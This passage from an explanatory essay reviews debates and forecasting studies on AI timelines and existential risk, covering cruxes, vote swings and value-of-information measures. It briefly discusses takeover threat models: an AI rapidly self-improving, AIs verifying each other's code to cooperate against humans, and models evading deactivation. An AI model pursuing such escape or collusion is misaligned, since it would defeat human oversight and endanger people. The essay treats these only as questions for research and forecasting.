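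The gap between Cotra and Kokotajlo was harder to pin down. Habryka asked whether it depended on AGI arriving while companies could still scale up quickly just by spending more money. Kokotajlo agreed that they differed on this, but said the difference came from the disagreements they were already discussing. He proposed that another crux was how to allow for delays. He would add a few years to a forecast, whereas he thought the other two would multiply it. But this could explain only part of the gap, because he was willing to move his median back by a few years but found it very implausible that he should add fifteen.

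Cotra doubted that they could get much further. She gave Kokotajlo's scenario about 25 per cent and he gave it about 50, a difference she described as one bit of evidence. (In odds, it is a factor of three, or about 1.6 bits.) Someone can easily pick up that much evidence over years of thinking about a subject and later find it hard to say where it came from.

The three did agree that they would all move towards shorter timelines if an AI trained on several kinds of video game could play an entirely new kind decently after the equivalent of an hour's practice. Erdil said that seeing this in 2025 would bring him substantially closer to Kokotajlo's view.

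The best test of Kokotajlo and Erdil's disagreement came from a dinner conversation after the dialogue was published. Kokotajlo is a philosopher who doesn't write code but has many ideas for machine-learning experiments. According to his comment on *AI Timelines*, he expected that AI assistants would probably be able to build and run most of these experiments for him within four years, while Erdil thought they probably wouldn't within fifteen. If it happened within four years, Erdil would update towards Kokotajlo's view, and if not, Kokotajlo would update towards Erdil's. This is very close to a double crux, and it has a set deadline. AI coding agents have improved so much since then that Kokotajlo looks likely to be right.

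None of the three seems to have changed their forecast much during the conversation. By the time readers reviewed it about a year later, Cotra's timelines had become substantially shorter, mainly because AI had improved at tasks lasting a few hours almost twice as fast as she expected. But she had also expected assistants that could book flights and do simple shopping, and they hadn't arrived. She noted that Kokotajlo gave their absence little weight as evidence for longer timelines, some people gave it a lot, and she was in between. Erdil had imagined AI winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in perhaps five years, but it took less than two.

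Kokotajlo and others later repeated part of the exercise with new groups, asking people to write out the future they considered most likely and then discuss it. Participants told him that the writing was more valuable than the discussion, so later rounds were mostly writing.

### What readers found difficult

Conversation is easier to write than an essay but often harder to read. The LessWrong moderator who recommended the timelines dialogue praised its opening summary because the format can be "a little tricky to wade through", and a moderator asked Elmore and Miles for a list of highlights. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) had a similar problem. It discussed research into how neural networks compute their answers, and its opening statement set the goal of reaching consensus or finding a crux. A moderator recommended it with some hesitation,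 because the best points were scattered and not developed quite deeply enough to think through.

In that dialogue, Ryan Greenblatt listed ways the research might be useful even if it didn't explain a model almost completely, and described his doubts about them. A reader suggested that the cruxes were whether the list was complete and whether the doubts were convincing. A careful reader can sometimes identify the cruxes more easily than the participants, who are busy replying to each other.

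Others wanted conversations that could branch. If one person makes three points and the other answers each with three more, there are nine points to deal with after two rounds and 27 after three. In a single column of messages, they have to write very long replies or drop most of the points. One reader proposed splitting such conversations into a tree. Another thought only some discussions needed this, and a third observed that people often want to answer several branches with one message, which a tree doesn't allow. A tree would also leave all 27 points to deal with. Cruxes are meant to help people choose which points matter, and a facilitator can help with that in a single column too.

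One reader thought dialogues took a lot of effort for little karma, and proposed letting people vote on each message so that others could skip to the best parts. That would have brought back the popularity contest that the designers wanted to avoid. Someone who had written several dialogues replied that each had taken much less time than a post.

### How much people used it

LessWrong doesn't seem to have published a total number of dialogues. *Dialogue (format)*, a tag page by Gyrodiot and Ravid, listed 58 posts in late 2025, but the tag is older than the dialogue feature and covers mostly fictional conversations. The clearest figure comes from LessWrong's 2023 user survey, in which 20 per cent of respondents said they knew how to make a dialogue, even though the team had promoted the feature heavily. This figure appears in the description of a Manifold market that asked traders to predict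 the 2024 survey result.

It takes much less to know how to make a dialogue than to make one. By March 2024, a user was telling others that they now had to visit someone's profile to find the option to start one.

The EA Forum, which shares much of LessWrong's software, added dialogues on 21 November 2023 for a week of discussion about where to donate. It invited people to use them to clarify their cruxes, and warned that it might remove the feature if few did. In the spring of 2025, the Forum's *DIY Debate Week April 28 May 4th* still encouraged users to write a dialogue with a friend and add a poll in which readers vote for whoever they agree with most. This is close to the contest that LessWrong's critics had objected to in 2023. Neither site seems to have promoted dialogues much in 2026.

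## Debates held before an audience

Some LessWrong users distrusted debates because people who want to win may stop caring who is right. In a debate before an audience, each speaker openly tries to win by persuading the listeners rather than the other speaker. Unlike a double crux or a dialogue, which fails if the participants learn nothing, such a debate can go well even if neither speaker changes their mind.

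As moderator of the 2021 conversations, Soares had hours to clear up misunderstandings. John Donvan, who moderated the public debates of Intelligence Squared US, described a much faster-paced job to Harris (2015), in *How Does a Debate Moderator Work?* Before each event he reminds the speakers that they may lose and should show the audience that they want to win. On stage he interrupts anyone who repeats themselves, strays from the motion or talks for more than about a minute and a half. If one side gets five minutes on a point, the other side needs five too, and a five-minute rebuttal from each brings the total to twenty.

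Donvan's team also drops subjects that are interesting but don't split people into two camps. The motion has to be a statement that one side affirms and the other denies. This leaves little room for answers such as "I would agree with you if...", which a search for cruxes depends on.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on sudden takeoff

In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued for months on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared, about whether AI would "foom". By this Yudkowsky meant that within weeks or hours, one AI would become far smarter than anything else, according to a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. They debated it in person in June 2011 at a private event held by the trading firm Jane Street Capital. In 2013, MIRI made the posts and the debate transcript into an e-book, which LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* recommends.

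The motion debated at Jane Street was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions did. Yudkowsky argued for the motion, and Hanson argued against it.

Hanson explained the central disagreement afterwards in *Debating Yudkowsky*, on Overcoming Bias. He thought it depended on how many powerful insights into the general design, or "architecture", of thinking remained undiscovered. If there are many, and one team builds an AI around the first, that AI might find the next one faster than all the other teams put together, redesign itself, and repeat. After a few weeks it might know more than the rest of the world combined. If such insights are rare, AI will improve mainly by accumulating knowledge and computing power, and no single team will get so far ahead.

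| Yudkowsky's evidence for powerful insights | Hanson's reply |
|---|---|
| Humans completely outcompeted chimpanzees | Humans accumulate knowledge through culture, which helps little until there is enough of it |
| People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others | Brain chemistry, or clever people marrying each other, could explain this |
| People make many specific errors of reasoning | Any mind has to trade accuracy for speed and cost |
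| The invention of science sped up progress in many fields | Science needed enough people in communication with each other, and no change to their brains |

Hanson also cited research finding that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. He pointed out that Eurisko, the AI program whose design Yudkowsky most respected, had led its author to conclude that the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge. But Hanson acknowledged that the author's next system, which contained a great deal of knowledge, still didn't learn fast.

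Hanson and Yudkowsky's disagreement over whether powerful insights remain to be found is close to a double crux. Hanson accepted that a world full of such insights could produce the takeover Yudkowsky feared, and Yudkowsky's case at Jane Street relied on such insights existing. Both knew what they disagreed about, but they had no way to count insights that nobody had found yet.

The audience first cast 45 votes for Yudkowsky and 40 for Hanson, then 32 for Yudkowsky and 33 for Hanson. Hanson put "won" in quotation marks and remarked that contrarians usually win such debates. A commenter on *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* noticed that the second count had 20 fewer votes, while the margin had changed by only six. If 13 of Yudkowsky's supporters and seven of Hanson's didn't vote the second time, the totals would have been the same without anyone changing their mind.

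Six years later, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games, and reached a superhuman level in three days. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted this as evidence for his side. Hanson had expected accumulated knowledge and specialised components from many companies to matter more than architecture, yet a simpler design played better without using centuries of human knowledge of Go. Yudkowsky admitted that he wouldn't have predicted AlphaGo, the program's predecessor, and that he had lost money betting against the speed of its progress, explaining that reality had turned out more extreme than his own position.

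Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was another simple, powerful tool like those computer science already had, such as methods for sorting lists. He thought a system as broad as the human mind would need a complicated combination of such tools, and estimated that at past rates of progress it might take centuries to build one. That estimate now looks far too long. Later language models contradicted parts of both men's expectations. A fairly simple design turned out to handle a very wide range of tasks, which supports Yudkowsky's view. But the models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and several companies built similar ones at about the same time, which is closer to what Hanson described.

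Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky persuaded the other, and they didn't fully agree on what each of them believed. In *Foom Debate, Again*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson quoted Yudkowsky's complaint about "reference class tennis", in which each side picks whichever set of past cases suits it. Hanson said the passage did not describe his position well. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* later put Hanson's probability of AI doom below 1 per cent and Yudkowsky's above 99 per cent.

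### The Munk Debate of June 2023

An audience filled Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto on 22 June 2023 to hear a debate on the motion "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat". According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, Max Tegmark of MIT and Yoshua Bengio of the Mila institute in Montreal spoke for the motion. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute spoke against it. Each speaker had a six-minute opening statement and a short rebuttal. Rudyard Griffiths then moderated about 40 minutes of open discussion before the closing statements.

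Karl von Wendt summarised the speakers' positions in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* and admitted that he was heavily biased towards the side that lost.

| Speaker | Will superhuman AI come in the foreseeable future? | Is AI an existential threat? |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark (for) | Yes | Yes, with a probability above 10 per cent |
| Bengio (for) | Yes, in 5 to 20 years | Yes |
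| LeCun (against) | Yes, though important elements are missing | No, because people will keep it under control |
| Mitchell (against) | No | No, the fear has no basis in science |

LeCun and Mitchell opposed the motion for different reasons. LeCun granted that superhuman AI could be dangerous but didn't believe anyone would be stupid enough to build an unsafe one. A likely crux for him was therefore whether developers know how to build a safe one. That question would have mattered little to Mitchell, who expected AI to stay below human level for a long time. Someone who voted against the motion could have agreed with either of them, and the two views call for very different policies.

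Before the debate, 67 per cent of the audience supported the motion and 33 per cent opposed it. Of those asked, 92 per cent said the debate might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end of the evening, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. The final figures were 64 to 36, and Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing against the motion and a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

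### What a vote swing can show

Munk Debates (2023) also summarised a news report as finding that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions. A swing doesn't show how many people changed their opinions, because switches in opposite directions cancel out. Between 3 and 69 per cent of the audience could have switched. The higher figure assumes that every opponent became a supporter and 36 per cent of the audience went the other way. Intelligence Squared US, which tracked individual voters, reported in PCMA's *How to Use Debate to Boost Audience Engagement* that 47 per cent of its listeners shifted their opinion in an average debate.

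The Toronto vote could also have shifted without anyone changing their mind. If half of the motion's opponents answered the email but only 44 per cent of its supporters did, the second vote would have come out at 64 to 36. The organisers didn't say how many people answered.

Even if the swing was real, it doesn't show that LeCun and Mitchell argued better, because the side that starts ahead has more supporters to lose and fewer opponents to win over. If each team had won over a tenth of the other's supporters, Tegmark and Bengio would have lost 6.7 points and gained 3.3, leaving them with 63.6 per cent, which rounds to the actual result.

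A continuing series provides better evidence of how audiences behave than a single debate. Liron Shapira's online series *Doom Debates* is about AI risk, but the best voting records come from Intelligence Squared US, a general series now called Open to Debate. Open to Debate published an analysis of 119 of its debates, in which the winning side's share of decided voters rose by an average of 10.3 percentage points. The median rise was 15.3 points for science and technology and 7.6 for politics, perhaps because listeners know less about technical subjects and have no party line to follow. The swing in the Munk debate was small by comparison. Positions that were popular at the start tended to lose support, especially on scientific subjects, which fits Hanson's remark about contrarians. *Winning a Debate*, a separate analysis of 88 debates from the series, found that when at least 60 per cent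 of listeners supported the motion beforehand, the opposing side won six times out of seven.

That analysis also found six debates in which the official loser had been more persuasive by another measure. One was a 2018 debate on whether safe spaces are dangerous. The side for the motion won over 44 per cent of the listeners who had opposed it, while the side against won over 26 per cent of those who had supported it. The side for the motion also did better among undecided listeners, but it lost because 57 per cent of the audience had agreed with it before the debate.

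Listeners can manipulate the result too. Harris told Donvan that she and her friends vote "undecided" at the start whatever they think, so that their second vote counts as a conversion. Donvan found this depressing but doubted that enough people did it to matter.

### An experiment at Harvard

Percentages for and against a motion don't measure how confident people are. Kestin and Soares (2026) measured credences directly in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. On 11 March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a physicist there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections collected from academics and AI safety researchers. One was that language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience had another 13 minutes for questions.

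Before and after the debate, listeners used the same anonymous survey to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 per cent. About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 of them.

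The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 89 people, 29 moved to a higher range, six moved to a lower one and 54 stayed in the same range. People who knew more about the subject moved less.

| Previous familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
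| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One other person had heard nothing about the subject before. Among those who knew a little, all nine who moved went up. If moves in either direction had been equally likely, the chance of this would have been 1 in 512. The experts' result is much weaker evidence because only two of them moved.

Average confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, with the largest increase among those who knew a little. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 per cent.

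Someone who has already heard an argument and adjusted to it has no reason to adjust again on hearing it repeated. Well-informed people should therefore move less, so small shifts don't show that the experts were stubborn. One reader in von Wendt's comments moved towards Bengio during the Munk Debate because they already knew and accepted everything the other side said. Repetition is a less convincing explanation when experts hardly move after long private exchanges in which they can question each other.

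The Harvard groups started with similar estimates, but by the end of the event, people who knew less about the subject gave higher estimates than people who knew more.

The study has serious weaknesses. Soares was both the speaker and one of its two authors, and there was no control group and no later survey to see whether the changes lasted. Some listeners may have felt they ought to report more worry after a talk that urged them to worry. People rated their previous knowledge only after the event, which could have changed how much they thought they had known. The audience was also unusual, with a median estimate before the talk in the 40 to 60 per cent range, whereas AI researchers answering a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 per cent. The results are good evidence that one evening can move interested newcomers towards the speaker's view, but they don't show whether the newcomers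 became more accurate or whether an opposing speaker would have moved them just as far the other way.

### Cruxes and concessions in recent debates

Speakers sometimes identify a crux on stage or soon afterwards. The programmer George Hotz debated Yudkowsky in August 2023 and wrote about it in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023). Hotz thought the crux was whether future AIs would resemble formal systems, which follow explicit rules, or the "inscrutable" tables of numbers inside today's models. He expected the latter. He was also glad to have found what he called an empirical disagreement. Yudkowsky thought superintelligent AIs could cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and Hotz thought they couldn't. In this game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate.

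The two points are probably connected. AIs that could read and verify each other's code could each promise to cooperate only if the other did, and so might act together against humans. Without that ability, they might remain rivals. Whether AIs could verify each other would be a useful crux, but nobody can test it on superintelligent AIs before they exist.

The most productive recent exchange began with two publications from April 2025. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, describes AI that automates AI research and then improves extremely fast. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Kokotajlo debated both of them in public, and Lifland debated Kapoor. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* then argued against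 six of Kapoor and Narayanan's theses, including the claim that people can control advanced AI well enough without aligning it.

In July 2025, Kapoor, Larsen and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They tried to find strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, failed. Carlini drafted a statement of what the two sides had in common, and the others rewrote it until it represented their views. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues published the result that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

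Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agreed that AI would be a fairly normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. Kapoor and Narayanan agreed that if developers built and deployed strong AGI within a decade, their own framework would have failed. By Sabien's standard this counts as success, since both sides accept the same if-then statement. But whether strong AGI will arrive soon is very close to the original question, so the debate moved to a similar question as much as to a more basic one.

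A more informative crux appears in a footnote, which quotes Kapoor and Narayanan as saying that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI. They expect a shortage of real-world data and other outside obstacles to hold it back. The *AI 2027* group expects automated research to overcome such obstacles. A reader asked what evidence in the next two or three years would change each side's mind most. According to the statement, the two groups were already working together on measurements that could distinguish between the futures they predict.

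Since April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen had also pushed their median dates for strong AGI two to four years later, to 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively. They attributed the change to events and to improvements in their forecasting model, not to their opponents' arguments.

Agreement between opponents doesn't make a forecast reliable. Everyone who signed the statement expected AI to still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Four months after the statement, Kestin and Soares could already cite new contributions AI had made to theoretical physics.

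### Winning and informing

Critics of public debate usually complain that it rewards winning. Defenders reply that it informs listeners and forces speakers to state their views clearly. *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) gives some evidence about how speakers win, drawn from the transcripts of 108 Intelligence Squared US debates. Winners took up more of their opponents' words than losers did, counting words that one side introduced during the open discussion and the other side then used at least twice. A statistical model using this and similar features picked the winner 63 to 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing.

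This is partly reassuring, because it means that ignoring the other side is a poor way to win. A LessWrong commenter who listened to the recording of the Jane Street debate found Hanson more effective than Yudkowsky, and wondered whether this was because Hanson summarised Yudkowsky's arguments before answering them. But engaging with a point is different from conceding it. When Zhang and colleagues had people read a sample of 50 of these words in context, the opponents were challenging the point in 26 cases and supporting it in seven. Most of the rest did not refer to the same idea. The winners also got more laughter than the losers.

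Evidence is mixed on whether debates force clear statements. After the Jane Street debate, Hanson summarised his side of a six-month argument in a single blog post. But even an attentive listener to the Munk Debate, von Wendt, first misreported Bengio as putting the probability of existential catastrophe at 10 to 50 per cent. Bengio wrote in to say that the figure was for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop. In a written dialogue, a partner could have caught this error before publication.

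Open to Debate's founder, Robert Rosenkranz, considers it a victory when listeners vote the same way before and after a debate but are surprised to find the other side's arguments respectable. This new respect may be the most valuable thing an audience gains, but votes don't measure it. Organisers could measure it by asking listeners, before and after the debate, to write down the best argument against their own view, and having the speakers who oppose that view mark the answers.

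## Adversarial collaboration and the measurement of cruxes

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents agree on what evidence would bear on their dispute and how each possible result should change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this on AI risk in spring 2023. It asked people worried about an AI catastrophe and people skeptical of one to look for cruxes together and put probabilities on them. Researchers could then calculate how much a crux should change one person's mind and how much it should narrow the gap between two people's forecasts. After eight weeks, the two groups' forecasts still differed by a factor of more than a hundred, and one of the best cruxes they found would close only about a twentieth of the gap.

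### The tournament of 2022

The study followed the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change or nuclear weapons, and "superforecasters", generalists with very good forecasting records. Participants exchanged arguments and had an incentive to make them persuasive. The median AI specialist gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent.

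Neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when no result will soon prove them wrong. As evidence, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were. The forecasting pattern is weak evidence of bias, though, because someone who expects a sudden takeoff would also make ordinary short-range forecasts and extreme long-range ones, as Yudkowsky did when he debated Christiano.

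In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned that ordinary tournaments were poorly suited to this subject because feedback comes too slowly and it is hard to find short-term events that reveal much about long-term risk. Responding to the tournament's results, the blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussing them alongside a dozen other topics wasn't enough to absorb them. The Institute designed the 2023 study to address both problems.

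### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists who had put the chance of AI extinction below 1 per cent in the tournament and explained their reasoning well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the Institute expected them to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10 per cent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended several of them.

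The project ran from 1 April to 31 May 2023. The Institute paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The sceptics had extra reading, including Karnofsky's essays on AI, and could question experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency.

Most of the discussion took place on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator. The two summarised each other's views and then tried to think of cruxes. This was close to a facilitated double crux, except that the researchers wanted questions that would have an answer by 2030.

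Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned 33 of them into forecasting questions that participants answered in about ten minutes each, then rewrote the most promising ones more carefully. Participants spent about an hour on each of the four resulting questions, one of which ran to 2070 instead of 2030.

### Measuring how much a crux matters to one person

Let A be the claim that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and B the claim that a proposed crux will come true. Participants gave their probabilities for A, for B, and for A if B came true. The researchers rearranged the averaging formula used earlier for Ana and Ben to calculate the probability of A if B did not come true.

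In one of the report's examples, a concerned participant puts the probability of A at 25 per cent and of B at 20 per cent. If B comes true, the participant's probability for A falls to 6.2 per cent. If B doesn't come true, the formula gives (0.25 − 0.2 × 0.062)/0.8, or 29.7 per cent. B might be a breakthrough in alignment, which would be very reassuring if it happened and mildly worrying if it didn't.

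Rosenberg and colleagues score such a crux by its value of information, meaning how much the person expects to learn from the answer. They use a logarithmic scale, because they think a move from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent often matters more than a move from 15 to 18. Their published figures follow from a standard measure of uncertainty called entropy. For a probability p, it is:

H(p) = −p log₁₀ p − (1 − p) log₁₀(1 − p)

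Entropy is zero when someone is certain and highest at 50 per cent. The value of information is the person's entropy now, minus the average entropy they expect to have once they know the answer:

VOI = H(P(A)) − [P(B) × H(P(A|B)) + P(not B) × H(P(A|not B))]

In the example, the entropy is 0.244 at 25 per cent, 0.101 at 6.2 per cent and 0.264 at 29.7 per cent. The expected entropy after learning the answer to the crux is 0.2 × 0.101 + 0.8 × 0.264, or about 0.232. The crux is therefore worth about 0.013, roughly 5 per cent of the 0.244 that the participant would gain from learning whether the catastrophe would happen.

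This was typical of each concerned participant's best crux. For the sceptics, the typical figure was nearly 10 per cent. Someone at 1 per cent would get about that much from a crux with a 20 per cent chance of coming true, if their estimate would rise to 3.37 per cent when it came true and fall to 0.41 per cent when it did not. None of these people would cross even odds, so their cruxes fail Sabien's strict test. The measure follows the looser view that being a crux is a matter of degree.

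It also gives little weight to dramatic but improbable events, which Rosenberg and colleagues call "red flags" when they would raise a forecast and "green flags" when they would lower it. If AIs killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, the median sceptic's forecast would rise from 0.1 to 1.3 per cent. But the median sceptic gave this only a 0.25 per cent chance, so the question had very little value of information. Someone whose forecast is 0.1 per cent can't consistently see more than a one in ten chance of it rising above 1 per cent, because that alone would imply a current forecast above 0.1 per cent.

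### Measuring whether a crux brings two people together

Because settling a crux can also drive two people further apart, Rosenberg and colleagues calculate a value of discrimination as well. They begin with what each person would gain by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right, scoring a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If the two forecasts are p and q, the two gains add up to:

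D = (p − q) × (log₁₀[p/(1 − p)] − log₁₀[q/(1 − q)])

The value of discrimination is the two people's current D minus the D they can expect after learning the answer. A positive value means that learning the answer should bring their views closer together. The two people usually disagree about how likely B is, so the researchers use the geometric mean of their odds.

The study's leading example is whether METR or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models can devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources, and evade deactivation outside a controlled environment. METR, which was called ARC Evals at the time, tests models for dangerous abilities. A sceptic the study calls Blake gave this outcome a 15 per cent chance, and Yael, from the concerned group, gave it 31.5 per cent.

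| | Blake's forecast of catastrophe | Yael's forecast of catastrophe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before they know | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find all three abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Their combined probability for the crux is 22.2 per cent. D is now 0.493, and would rise to 0.696 after a positive answer or fall to 0.401 after a negative one. Its expected value is 0.466, a little over 5 per cent lower than now. Rosenberg and colleagues apply this percentage to the gap of 22.7 points and report that it would narrow by about 1.2 points. Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives a narrowing of about 1.0 points.

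Even this small gain depends on whose probability for the crux is right. A consistent forecaster can't expect the answer to lower their own forecast on average, so with Yael's 31.5 per cent, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points. With Blake's 15 per cent, the gap falls by about 1.8 points. The pair would therefore converge mainly because Yael thinks the abilities are more likely to appear than Blake does, and so would be more surprised if they didn't.

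### What the participants found

The median forecast in the concerned group fell from 25 to 20 per cent during the project, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and none raised theirs. The arguments account for little of this slight apparent convergence. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to react. Three of the six said they had become less worried because of new attention to regulation. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, and another now thought it more likely that AI would take over without causing what the study defined as a catastrophe.

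*Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, a version of the research published in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025, covers two studies. According to the abstract on Philip Eyrikson Tetlock's Wharton School page, neither group changed its long-term risk estimates, but participants recorded which cruxes would sway them by 2030.

The two groups' best cruxes were largely different. This table shows each crux's value to the median member of each group, as a share of an oracle's value.

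| What might happen by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of catastrophe | 2.43% | 0% |
| Major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2.04% | 0.00% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group agree that alignment has a solution in principle | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| Evaluators find the three dangerous abilities | 1.35% | 0.90% |
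| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5 per cent or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Superforecasters are over 90 per cent sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0% | 0.45% |

Each group's best crux was whether people like its own members would change their minds. The five alignment researchers were Christiano, Soares, Ngo, Shah and Neel Nanda, all of whom except Nanda had taken part in the MIRI conversations. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably saw a change of mind among people they trusted as a sign of important new evidence, rather than planning simply to follow their peers. That is sensible, but such a crux doesn't identify the evidence, so it gives nobody anything to investigate now.

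It can also drive the groups apart. Riley, a concerned participant, put the chance of catastrophe at 30 per cent and would move to 15 if the alignment researchers became less worried, or to about 34 if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic, would stay at 0.0000001 per cent either way. Both thought it unlikely that the researchers would become less worried, so their disagreement should grow by about 10 per cent.

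The question about dangerous abilities was expected to narrow disagreement the most. One of its two versions was the strongest shared crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant, while the next best question was the strongest for only seven. The median sceptic would raise their risk forecast from 0.1 to 1 per cent if evaluators found the abilities, but gave this only a 1 per cent chance. The median concerned participant gave it a 25 per cent chance, and would lower their risk forecast to about 23 per cent if evaluators found nothing. Most of the expected convergence therefore comes from the concerned group becoming slightly less worried if years pass without evaluators finding the abilities.

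Several popular topics had no value as cruxes for the median member of either group. These included whether the US economy would grow by an average of 4 per cent a year, whether the government would require tests before companies deploy AI, and whether AI would become a partisan issue. Many participants didn't think 4 per cent growth would be very surprising, or couldn't say what it would imply about risk.

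Much faster economic growth would change most participants' forecasts, but in different directions. The median concerned participant gave a 43 per cent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in some year before 2070, and the median sceptic gave 2 per cent. If it happened, ten of the 22 participants would become more worried, eight less worried, and four wouldn't change their forecasts. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, and others thought it would show that dangerous AI was close. Christiano and Yudkowsky had spent a lot of time on whether growth like this would happen, but people who agree about that can still disagree about whether it would be good news.

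### Whether the two sides understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the lasting disagreement. One was Alexander's, that the two sides hadn't spent enough time on each other's arguments. At the end of the study, the researchers asked all participants for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups gave largely the same answers. For example, both said that sceptics think killing everyone is hard and theoretical arguments need real examples, while concerned participants think alignment is technically difficult and progress is fast.

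The researchers call this moderate evidence against the explanation, which seems right. Participants had time to learn the arguments, and most were satisfied with the other group, though three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied. But the researchers judged the summaries themselves and didn't ask participants whether their opponents had understood them. Some participants said their opponents hadn't. Summarising an argument is also easier than reasoning from inside another worldview, which is what Ngo recommended after his debate with Yudkowsky.

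### Expectations for 2030 and for the next thousand years

The groups also disagreed about the next few years, but this second possible explanation accounted for little of the gap, since any one crux would typically remove at most 5 to 10 per cent of it. The researchers did not ask what would happen if several cruxes came true together. If beliefs about AI risk rest on many considerations, as Lewis argued about difficult questions in general, a combination might explain much more. Participants may also have missed the best cruxes, or 2030 may be too early to reveal much about 2100.

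The researchers found much stronger evidence for a third explanation, that the groups had different expectations about the longer term. The groups nearly agreed about when very capable AI would arrive. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95 per cent of economically important mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88 per cent. They disagreed about how soon this would become dangerous, if it ever did. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450 and three sceptics said it would never happen.

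The sceptics gave several reasons for the delay. The last few per cent of tasks could take a long time, as they have with self-driving cars, and skill with physical objects might lag behind reasoning. People might also decide not to use such an AI widely. The median sceptic gave a 20 per cent chance that powerful AI would be developed by 2100 but not widely used, compared with 4 per cent for the median concerned participant.

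At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a very large fall in human well-being.

| When the first bad outcome happens | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

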